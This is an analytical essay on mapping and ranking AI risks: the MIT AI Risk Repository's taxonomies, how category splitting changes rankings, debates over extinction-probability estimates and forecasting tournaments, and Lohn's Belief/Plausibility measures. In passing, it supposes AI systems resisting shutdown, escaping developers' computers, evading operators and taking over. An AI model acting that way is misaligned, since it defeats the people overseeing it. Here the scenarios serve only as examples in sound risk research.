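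Slattery and colleagues had a more practical reason. They chose to cover as many risks as they could, accepting some loss of precision, and report that "we could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks". They would like somebody to estimate likelihood and severity to help people decide which risks and remedies to put first. An overlapping team then produced the ranking by 272 experts and wrote in the summary that "Effective risk management requires prioritization".

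Both teams present mapping as a step to take before setting priorities, so neither objects to ranking in principle. Bengio and colleagues write that governments commissioned their survey so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. Anyone who thinks people should never rank the whole field needs a further argument, for example that nobody can estimate the probabilities or that the harms have no common unit.

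### How the MIT repository works

Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a public database of 1,725 risks. They released it in 2024, have added to it since, and described it in the journal *Patterns* in 2026.

The team looked for documents that proposed a general scheme for classifying AI risks. Searches and early advice from experts produced 17,288 records, of which 43 met the criteria. Later recommendations added 31 more, bringing the total to 74 by December 2025. The team then copied out the risks as each document presented them.

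They did this partly because writers on AI risk use the same word for different things. "Privacy" can mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data, or that citizens are free from government surveillance. Two officials could both promise to protect privacy from AI and have different laws in mind.

The first of the repository's two classifications, the Domain Taxonomy, sorts risks by type of hazard or harm. It has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains.

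| Domain | Subdomains | One of its risks | Share of documents that mention the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | Unequal treatment by race or gender | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | Leaks of personal data | 67% |
| Misinformation | 2 | False statements that a system generates by accident | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | Fraud and scams | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | Emotional dependence on AI | 52% |
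| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | Concentration of power | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's goals | 78% |

One taxonomy can include both present harms and speculative hazards because it can list a risk that has not harmed anyone and has no estimated probability. Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. A biased hiring tool and a superintelligence that nobody has built both meet this definition, and both can be classified by the kind of damage they might do.

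The researchers adapted the domains from a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. Many of the collected risks didn't fit its six areas, most often those about safety failures, security attacks, and competition or weak governance. The team kept revising the categories until all the relevant risks had a place, adding the seventh domain, on AI system safety.

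*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) covers a similar range of risks more compactly. It draws on 86 papers and lists 13 categories, including both structural discrimination and loss of control.

The repository's second classification, the Causal Taxonomy, covers how a risk comes about. It adapts a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy and has three parts:

- Entity is whoever or whatever causes the risk, either a human or an AI system.
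- Intent is whether the risk is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal.
- Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

Each part also has an "other" category for mixed or unclear cases. The documents attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They presented 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it.

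### The three cases in both classifications

The hiring tool, help with a weapon, and loss of control fit the definitions as follows.

| | Hiring tool | Help with a weapon | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Discrimination and toxicity | Malicious actors and misuse | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| Subdomain | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |
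| Entity | AI or human | Human | AI |
| Intent | Unintentional | Intentional | Intentional, if the system takes control to reach a goal |
| Timing | After deployment | After deployment | Before or after deployment |

The hiring tool could appear under both "human" and "AI" in the entity category, because Slattery and colleagues coded each risk as its source presented it. One document might attribute women's lower scores to the software, and another to the people who trained it on the firm's old records. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between human and AI is a simplification, since many risks arise from the interaction of the two. The choice still matters to a regulator, because a technical standard might help if the system's behaviour is at fault, whereas careless choices by staff might call for training requirements.

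Loss of control can count as "intentional" even if no person wanted it. If an AI system resists shutdown because it could not otherwise finish its task, the resistance is an expected result of pursuing the system's own goal. The same events would count as human and unintentional in a document that traced them to a developer's mistake in specifying the goal.

Gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back, may belong elsewhere. The closest subdomain is "loss of human agency and autonomy", under human-computer interaction. A list with a single entry for loss of control would hide this difference, which affects who could reduce the risk. A developer might prevent a sudden escape by securing its own computers, but gradual loss of control depends on choices by thousands of employers and public agencies.

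"Timing" is the part that readers are most likely to misunderstand. It records whether a risk occurs before or after a system is deployed, not how soon the harm will arrive. Slattery and colleagues count a system as deployed once end users, and not just its developers, have the product. If the hiring tool rejects a qualified woman this morning, the harm is post-deployment. If an AI system escapes from its developer's computers in 2040, before its release, that risk is pre-deployment. The 62% of risks that come after deployment could therefore include any mixture of today's harms and distant ones.

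Distinguishing between risks before and after release helps show who can act on them, since it is mainly the developer who can act before release, while customers, courts and regulators can also act afterwards. The distinction is not entirely clear-cut, because developers keep retraining and updating systems that people already use.

### Maps by source and by severity

Bengio and colleagues use three categories and cover eight risks:

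- Malicious use includes criminal uses of fake content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
- Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks, which result from widespread use of AI across society, include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices.

These categories separate risks by their source. Fraud and an engineered pandemic are grouped together because both involve somebody using AI to do harm, although one may cost a victim a few hundred dollars and the other may kill millions. Loss of control is in the same category as a chatbot that invents facts or writes faulty code. This grouping is useful for finding remedies, since the same safeguards might stop both a fraudster and a terrorist, but it is a poor guide to how much harm either could do. Bengio and colleagues add that a risk may belong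 to several categories.

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* includes loss of control among its systemic risks, while Bengio and colleagues classify it as a malfunction. They differ in how they define "systemic", not in what they mean by loss of control. The taxonomy follows the European Union's AI Act in using "systemic" for large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies, so it excludes smaller risks. It would cover discrimination across a whole labour market but not one small firm's biased hiring tool.

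Grey and Segerie go further towards ranking. They classify risks by both cause (misuse, misalignment and systemic effects) and severity (individual and local, catastrophic, and existential). They chose the causes to show where people could intervene, and the severity levels because understanding severity "helps prioritize limited resources". They want readers to see which risks need immediate attention and which need longer-term preparation.

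The levels form a coarse ordinal scale. Hiring bias is below permanent loss of control, but two existential risks are not ranked against each other. The grid orders outcomes more than risks. It doesn't include probability, so an almost impossible route to extinction would still be at the top level. A single hazard can also belong to several levels, since an AI-assisted pathogen might kill ten people or a billion.

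Severity also influences how much space each risk gets. Grey and Segerie concentrate on developments that might be catastrophic or existential. Their chapter has sections on biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass unemployment, but none on discrimination, which they mention mainly as an example of an individual or local risk.

Grey and Segerie also leave races between developers out of their main categories. They call races a "risk amplifier" because they make other risks more likely and more severe. Slattery and colleagues instead list competitive dynamics as one of the repository's 24 subdomains. The MIT panel rated each subdomain separately, so competitive dynamics received its own score and tied for first place. It would not have appeared on a list drawn from Grey and Segerie's main categories.

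### Hidden rankings

A map that isn't meant to rank risks may still suggest an order by what it includes, where it places each risk and how often each one appears.

Omitting a risk is probably the strongest signal that it is a low priority. A minister who read only the 2026 survey by Bengio and colleagues would find sections on eight risks but none on discrimination, and could easily forget that the editors had left that topic to other bodies.

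Some critics of talk about extinction think that even listing a speculative scenario beside documented harms gives it too much credit. Their suspicion might be strengthened by Bengio and colleagues, who give loss of control about eight pages, more than any of the other seven risks. AI-generated content and criminal activity gets about five, despite its many documented victims. An unfamiliar and disputed scenario may simply take longer to explain, but a reader who judged importance by length would conclude that loss of control matters most.

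Readers can misjudge the order of categories in the same way. In the MIT repository, discrimination comes first and AI system safety comes last. The researchers probably kept the order of Weidinger's six areas and added the new domain at the end. The numbering is not a ranking, but readers would have to read the description of the method to find that out.

Grey and Segerie put two risks in boxes marked "optional note". The first is that people could lose their sense of purpose when AI does everything better than they can, and the second is that the future could contain vastly more suffering than all of human history. The second would be among the worst outcomes in the chapter on a scale of severity, yet it is labeled as something readers may skip.

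There are several reasons not to rank risks by how many documents name them, even though that count looks more objective. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of the repository's documents, weapons and cyberattacks in 60%, and misalignment in 49%.

The documents aren't independent of one another. Three of the 74 are taxonomies with Weidinger as lead author, and all three cover discrimination and toxicity. Writers also tend to build on earlier lists, so a category can become common because an influential paper included it.

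How often documents mention a risk also has little to do with how severe experts think it is. Only 21% of the documents mention competitive dynamics and 26% mention dangerous capabilities, but the two tied for first when the MIT panel rated severity.

Counting individual entries gives yet another ranking. Exposure to toxic content makes up 8% of the risks in the database and unfair discrimination 6%, although nearly twice as many documents mention discrimination than toxic content. Some authors probably list hate speech, violence and pornography as separate risks, where others would list one.

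Even if the counts were perfect, it would be unclear how to interpret them, because a risk that few documents mention might be unimportant or neglected. Slattery and colleagues lean towards thinking that AI welfare and multi-agent risks are neglected, and suggest that future frameworks cover them more often.

### How splitting a category moves it down a list

A map's authors also decide how finely to divide the risks, and this can change any ranking that somebody later builds on the map. The MIT panel put the probability that weapons and cyberattacks would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 21%, the second highest of the 24. Suppose the authors of the taxonomy had divided this category into cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Suppose also that the three parts are equally likely to cause a catastrophe and mutually exclusive, so that at most one of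 them will do so. Each part then has a probability of

21% ÷ 3 = 7%

The panel gave 17 other risks a probability of at least 10%. The combined category ranks second by probability of catastrophe, but if it were split, none of its parts could rank higher than 18th. Weapons would drop out of the top ten, although the danger from them would be the same.

The result is similar if the parts are independent, so that more than one could cause a catastrophe. Each would then need a probability of about 7.6% for the chance of at least one catastrophe to be 21%:

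1 − (1 − 0.076)³ ≈ 0.21

But if every catastrophe would involve all three kinds of weapon, each part keeps the full 21%. Weapons would then take three of the top four places, and the danger would look larger than before. Without knowing how much the parts overlap, nobody can say whether splitting a category will make its danger look larger or smaller.

Existing maps group risks differently. Bengio and colleagues treat cyberattacks separately from biological and chemical weapons, while the repository puts all of them in one subdomain. The repository also separates unfair discrimination from unequal performance across groups, such as when a speech-recognition tool makes more errors with some accents than others. A panel that rated those two risks as one category might have placed it higher than either part.

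Splitting a category matters less to a funder who divides money in proportion to expected harm. Three mutually exclusive parts, each with a 7% chance and equally severe outcomes, would together receive as much as one category with a 21% chance. Splitting matters a great deal for top-five lists and for cut-offs, such as the 10% probability of catastrophe in MIT's headline finding. If the panel had rated 50 narrower categories, far fewer of them might have reached 10%.

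### Marking the evidence and the gaps

Defenders of mapping can grant that no map is neutral and reply that whoever draws one can state what it is based on and what it lacks. Bengio and colleagues identify evidence gaps for each risk. On fake content, they note that most evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, that few studies cover whole populations, and that victims are often too embarrassed to report it. Readers then know that a low number of reports doesn't show the harm is rare. In one survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had created intimate images of them without their consent.

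Researchers who rank risks can be just as open about uncertainty and limitations. Saeri and colleagues, for example, published confidence intervals and a long list of limitations. But readers can easily remember that a risk came third and forget the caveats, whereas an unranked map gives them no position to remember.

According to *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a page on the MIT AI Risk Repository's website, the database links every risk to the paper it came from, with quotations and page numbers. Anyone can use these links to check that a paper described the risk, but that doesn't establish that the risk is real. The links don't show whether the paper had case records, a laboratory test or only an argument, so biased hiring and a machine takeover can look equally well supported. A map that also graded the evidence would be more informative, but some readers would then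 rank the risks by grade, much as El Louadi's two levels put observable risks ahead of speculative ones.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in how they sorted the risks. A single researcher usually decided where each risk belonged, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices. They also left out documents in languages other than English and documents about only one type of risk, such as unfair decision-making. A regulator who needs a detailed account of bias in hiring therefore knows to look for more specialised work. But the researchers may not know about a harm described only in Hindi or Portuguese, which makes it harder to warn readers that it is missing.

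## Whether the probability of an AI catastrophe can be estimated

Ranking AI risks by expected harm requires an estimate of how likely each one is. A bank can estimate the probability of fraud from its past records, but there are no records of human extinction. When the stakes are very large, a small error in the probability can reorder the whole ranking. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that the available estimates are guesses and that governments should not act on them. They say nobody has found a reliable way to estimate the probability of human extinction from AI, though they don't object in principle to assigning a probability to a unique event.

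### Counting, deducing and guessing

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by counting past cases, by deducing it from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. The estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers they include, but it is still good enough for setting premiums. Reference classes are harder to find for political events. No country had left the euro by 2015, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, suggests that a Greek exit could still be compared with other failed negotiations or other withdrawals from international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that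 caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster would need to know.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas the future of AI depends on inventions and government decisions that no equation describes. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption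 is much less well supported than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't help predict whether people would stay in control.

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in a large forecasting tournament gave for their numbers and found mostly speculation that anyone could offer. Participants suggested, for example, that an AI system might talk the operators of critical equipment into handing it over, or that it might look for resources in space and leave Earth alone.

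Guesses are especially a problem for governments, because they impose their decisions on people who may disagree. Restricting the open release of AI models harms the companies and researchers who would have used them, and Narayanan and Kapoor think those people are entitled to a justification they couldn't reasonably reject. An expert's guess of 10% doesn't meet that standard, though a company is free to use such a forecast for its own decisions.

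Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom. It is fair to demand a justification for a ban, but the same demand applies to permission. A government that lets companies build a dangerous system exposes its citizens to the danger, and they could ask for a justification too. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. That is a claim about how a probability would change, yet they hold that nobody can estimate that probability.

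### Two forecasters that a track record can't tell apart

People often trust forecasters with good track records without asking for their reasons, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a track record can justify the same trust in forecasts of extinction. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, hardly anyone would believe it, because skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another.

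They add a mathematical argument about rare events. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. When the true chance is one in a million, G's forecast is 10,000 times too high. F is clearly better, and the argument concerns how many forecasts it would take to show this.

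The penalty for a forecasting error depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 1% forecast of something that never happens therefore receives a penalty of only 0.01², or 0.0001. The logarithmic score is based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result, so confident mistakes are penalized much more heavily.

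Call G's minimum forecast ε, which here is 0.01. The forecasters differ only on events less likely than ε, which make up a fraction ε of the total. On those events, F's average advantage is roughly ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it shrinks to about ε² and ε³, or one part in 10,000 and one in a million. Luck affects the average score much more than that until the number of forecasts is enormous. Because the effect of luck falls only with the square root of that number, the forecasts needed grow with the square of how small the advantage is:

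logarithmic score: 1/(ε²)² = 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸, or a hundred million forecasts

Brier score: 1/(ε³)² = 1/ε⁶ = 10¹², or a trillion forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating rare dangers is impossible to detect in practice.

That goes too far, because the huge numbers depend on how the test is set up. F and G forecast different events, and they would give equally good answers on 99% of them. If both instead forecast the same 1,000 rare events, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%, G would expect ten of them to happen and F about five. A rough calculation suggests that between one and two thousand such events would give F a 95% chance of the better score under either rule. Collecting that many would be laborious but possible. The example of the aliens is the more serious objection, because we still wouldn't know whether a talent for predicting rare bank failures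 extends to human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They further argue that the logarithmic scoring rule rewards caution, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. An unsure forecaster does best by reporting the mean of the probabilities they consider possible. If they think 0.0001%, 0.1% and 3% are equally likely to be right, the mean is about 1%, ten times the middle value. But the scoring argument doesn't show that the estimates are inflated, because calculating expected harm requires the mean.

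### The estimates so far

Narayanan and Kapoor took most of their numbers from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind up to 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate. Others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more.

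*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much, even though participants had months to argue and an incentive to persuade one another. It suggests that people may have looked for evidence that confirmed their views, since a forecast about 2100 carries little risk of embarrassment. In support of this, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

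Other people's reports of the results can omit this disagreement. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* is about the MIT panel's much less demanding definition of catastrophe, but it also gives the tournament's estimate of extinction from AI as "near 3 per cent", which was the experts' median alone.

In 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. The definition covered extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the medians were 20% and 0.12%. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) cites the initial 250-fold gap as a sign of how little people agree. But the organisers had recruited the two groups because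 they disagreed, so the gap is weak evidence of how far apart two randomly chosen experts would be.

The same participants were much closer when asked about a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon disaster might come and whether it would be final.

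More recent estimates vary just as widely. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts a 25% estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with the experts' estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 for an AI-related catastrophe. The institute's spring 2026 survey asked about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

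| Who | Event | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction from AI | – | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI | – | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, 2023 (initial) | Existential catastrophe from AI | – | 25% |
| Sceptics, 2023 (initial) | Existential catastrophe from AI | – | 0.1% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe | 2% | – |

The rows cover different events and deadlines, which any comparison between them has to allow for. But even for the same event and deadline, the estimates are too far apart to settle many comparisons with other risks. If another danger had a well-established 1% chance of killing everyone by 2100, extinction from AI would rank above it on the median AI expert's estimate and below it on the median superforecaster's.

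Narayanan and Kapoor reissued their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, writing that the latest estimates were "no more rigorous" than those of 2024. They are not opposed to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI and considers its work extremely valuable.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

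The 2022 tournament also included questions with early deadlines, and 38 of the 172 now have answers. Four concerned AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. One of these tests was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what happened.

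| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both expected too little progress. The experts were better calibrated by the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared later forecasts with 18 months of AI development. He found that superforecasters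 and the general public had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

Specialists have predicted AI progress better than superforecasters, which weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's side arguments. They said that anyone who trusts estimates of extinction risk at all should prefer the superforecasters', because trained generalists usually predict better than specialists.

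The Olympiad result doesn't show that the specialists are right about extinction. A forecast of extinction multiplies the chance that someone builds a sufficiently powerful system by the chance that such a system would kill everyone, and the Olympiad result is evidence only about the first. Suppose a sceptic puts the first at 10% and the second at 3%, which gives 0.3% overall. If rapid progress persuades the sceptic that powerful AI is 90% likely, the total rises ninefold to 2.7%, even though the sceptic has learned nothing about what a powerful system would do.

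The tournament also didn't show whose view of long-run risk to trust. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both groups had been too optimistic about green technology, for instance. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so selecting the most accurate forecasters would have given no clear reason to favour high estimates over low ones.

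More questions will resolve in 2030, but they may not settle much either. The 2023 groups searched for events that would bring their views closer together, and expected one of the best they found to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of their disagreement came from different long-run expectations of AI and different general outlooks. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought more intelligent species had often wiped out less intelligent ones.

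Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments fit existential risk badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-run proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. One partial remedy is to reward forecasters for predicting one another's estimates, so they can be scored before 2100. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has worked elsewhere, for example on the effects of Covid-19 policies. They object that when there is little evidence to find, forecasters may anchor on the last published median, and their estimates could then converge without becoming more accurate.

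### What refusing to give a number leaves out

Defenders of explicit probabilities can accept much of this and still want numbers. People interpret phrases such as "very unlikely" so differently that two officials can agree on the wording while their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a hundred. People who give dated estimates can also be held accountable for them. If someone's forecasts repeatedly misjudge the pace of AI, others can see this and trust that person's forecasts for the next few years less.

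Numerical estimates also make contradictions easier to find. Suppose an adviser puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and says such an attack would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These estimates are inconsistent, because the chance that the attack happens and extinction follows is 1% × 0.1%, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her total. If she had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying", the inconsistency would have been hidden.

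Defenders of a single ranking argue that a policymaker who rejects the published estimates still has to guess, but does so without stating the guess. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, points out that people who make decisions on complex topics already rely on implicit forecasts, their own and other people's.

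Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that writing down a guess doesn't justify it, and that a number may seem more authoritative than it is. They mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They would have reserved that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. They think experts express vague fears as precise figures, which policymakers then translate back into vague fears.

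Khan's case can support either side. Her number let others see that her "optimism" allowed for roughly a one-in-seven chance of doom, but it didn't make her judgement well founded. Explicit numbers are good for finding out what people think and whether their views are consistent. But ranking risks by those numbers requires them to be close enough to the truth to get the order right.

### Smaller disasters as a check

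Some AI disasters would happen often enough, or soon enough, to test a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a project in which several AI models forecast catastrophes every week. Each model searches the web and submits a probability with a short explanation. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the disasters range from those that would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds to those that would kill a tenth of humanity. The models put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

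As Harford says, people can observe the smaller losses and might learn something about the larger risks from them. Scientists estimate asteroid impacts in a similar way, but with AI nobody knows how the small cases relate to the large ones. An AI-enabled fraud that costs a billion pounds and an AI takeover may have different causes, so a hundred frauds might be no help in estimating the chance of a takeover. A run of incidents in which AI systems evaded their operators would be more relevant, though counting them would still not measure how often takeovers happen.

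*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. The models' general skill therefore doesn't settle whether they can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Models that search the web may also find the estimates they are supposed to check, in which case their agreement with the experts would be little evidence that those estimates are right.

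Premise 3 of the argument for a single list, that people can estimate probabilities well enough to compare the risks, is therefore much better supported for some risks than for others. Forecasters can test their estimates for AI-enabled fraud, and perhaps for cyberattacks that cost billions. They can explain their reasons for an estimate of extinction risk, but no test yet shows whose estimate to use.

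### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would still quantify the risk, but not reduce it to one number. He distinguishes randomness, such as which face of a die lands up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is printed on the faces. Probability handles randomness well, but Lohn thinks ignorance is most of the problem in estimating existential risk from AI.

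He asks readers to imagine a six-sided die of which they have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. Three different questions about the next roll then have three different answers:

- How much evidence is there for a star? One face in six is known to have one, so the answer is 1/6, or about 17%. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How much remains possible once the evidence against a star has been removed? Two faces are known to be blank, which leaves 4/6, or about 67%. This is Plausibility.
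- How likely is a star? One of the three visible faces has one, so a reasonable estimate is 1/3, or about 33%.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility is the share of unseen faces, 3/6. If someone revealed them all, both numbers would equal the probability.

Lohn records such a judgement as a confidence triplet, [C, N, I]. C is the certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and the die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The other measures follow from it:

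Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C/(C + N)

Suppose two experts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%. The first has the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], and the second has [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The formula gives the same probability for both, since 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75) and 0.001/(0.001 + 0.003) both equal 0.25.

| | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.25 | 0.001 |
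| Probability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Plausibility | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Two experts could both estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% but differ greatly in how much they claim to know. The first claims to know everything relevant and expects to learn nothing more, like someone who has examined a four-sided die and found a star on one side. The second has almost no evidence either way and can rule out almost nothing, so more research might completely change their estimate. A policymaker who heard only "25%" from each would not know about this difference.

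The distinction can also show what a disagreement is about. Lohn points out that the sceptics and the concerned group of 2023 could, mathematically, have had the same Belief in catastrophe. A sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, and a concerned participant with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would put it at 25%. They would agree on how strong the case for catastrophe is and differ over the case against it. Lohn doesn't claim that the groups thought this. Their stated reasons suggest to him that the concerned group had more Belief, but nobody asked the extra question that would have settled it.

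Probabilities can express some of this too, since someone can report a range of values or say how much an estimate would change if they learned a particular fact. Lohn accepts that ranges are simpler and more familiar, but he thinks they often require assumptions about their shape that nobody can justify.

His own formula for probability also depends on an assumption, namely that the hidden faces have stars in the same proportion as the visible ones. Someone who gave each hidden face an even chance of having a star would expect two and a half stars in all and put the probability at about 42% instead of 33%. By the same method, the second expert's figure rises from 25% to 49.9%, while the first expert's stays at 25%. When this much is unknown, the probability depends mostly on how the analyst treats the unknown part.

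The results also depend on how an analyst combines experts' judgements. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another 20%, and the rest of each judgement is ignorance. If their evidence is independent, the combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the combined Belief in a catastrophe is 0.32. Now suppose the remaining 85% and 80% are certainty that no catastrophe will happen. The experts then agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, agree on safety with a weight of 0.68, and contradict each other over the remaining 0.29. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Dempster's rule discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, so both numbers become 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042.

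Two experts who say "15%" and "20%" can produce a combined Belief anywhere from 0.03 to 0.32, depending on what they meant and which rule the analyst picked. Experts on AI have often read the same papers, so treating them as independent would also count some evidence twice. Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging when experts share evidence. He admits that the rules can give strange results, and that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts "to quantify the unknowable". He recommends them mainly because they help people communicate what they do and don't know.

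### When two risks change places

Separating these numbers helps show why reasonable people might rank the same risks differently. In this invented example, an AI-assisted pathogen and a loss of control would each kill ten million people, and an analyst has assigned them the following triplets.

| | AI-assisted pathogen | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Triplet [C, N, I] | [0.10, 0.30, 0.60] | [0.02, 0.08, 0.90] |
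| Belief | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability, by Lohn's formula | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Probability, with ignorance split evenly | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Plausibility | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The pathogen ranks first by Belief and by Lohn's probability. Loss of control ranks first by Plausibility, and also by probability if the analyst splits the ignorance evenly. The evidence and severity are the same in every row.

Someone who wants governments to act on documented danger will tend to compare Belief, which resembles the ranking by evidence that puts present harms first. But Belief stays low for a danger that nobody has investigated, even if the danger is real. Someone who thinks that a disaster must be ruled out before anyone can ignore it will look at Plausibility instead. This is close to 1 for any outcome that nobody has investigated, however absurd, so a list in that order would start with whatever people understood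 least. Plausibility can also rise when an analyst trusts an expert less. If the analyst decides that an expert with the triplet [0.2, 0.8, 0] is only 30% reliable, the triplet becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7], and the Plausibility of catastrophe rises from 0.2 to 0.76.

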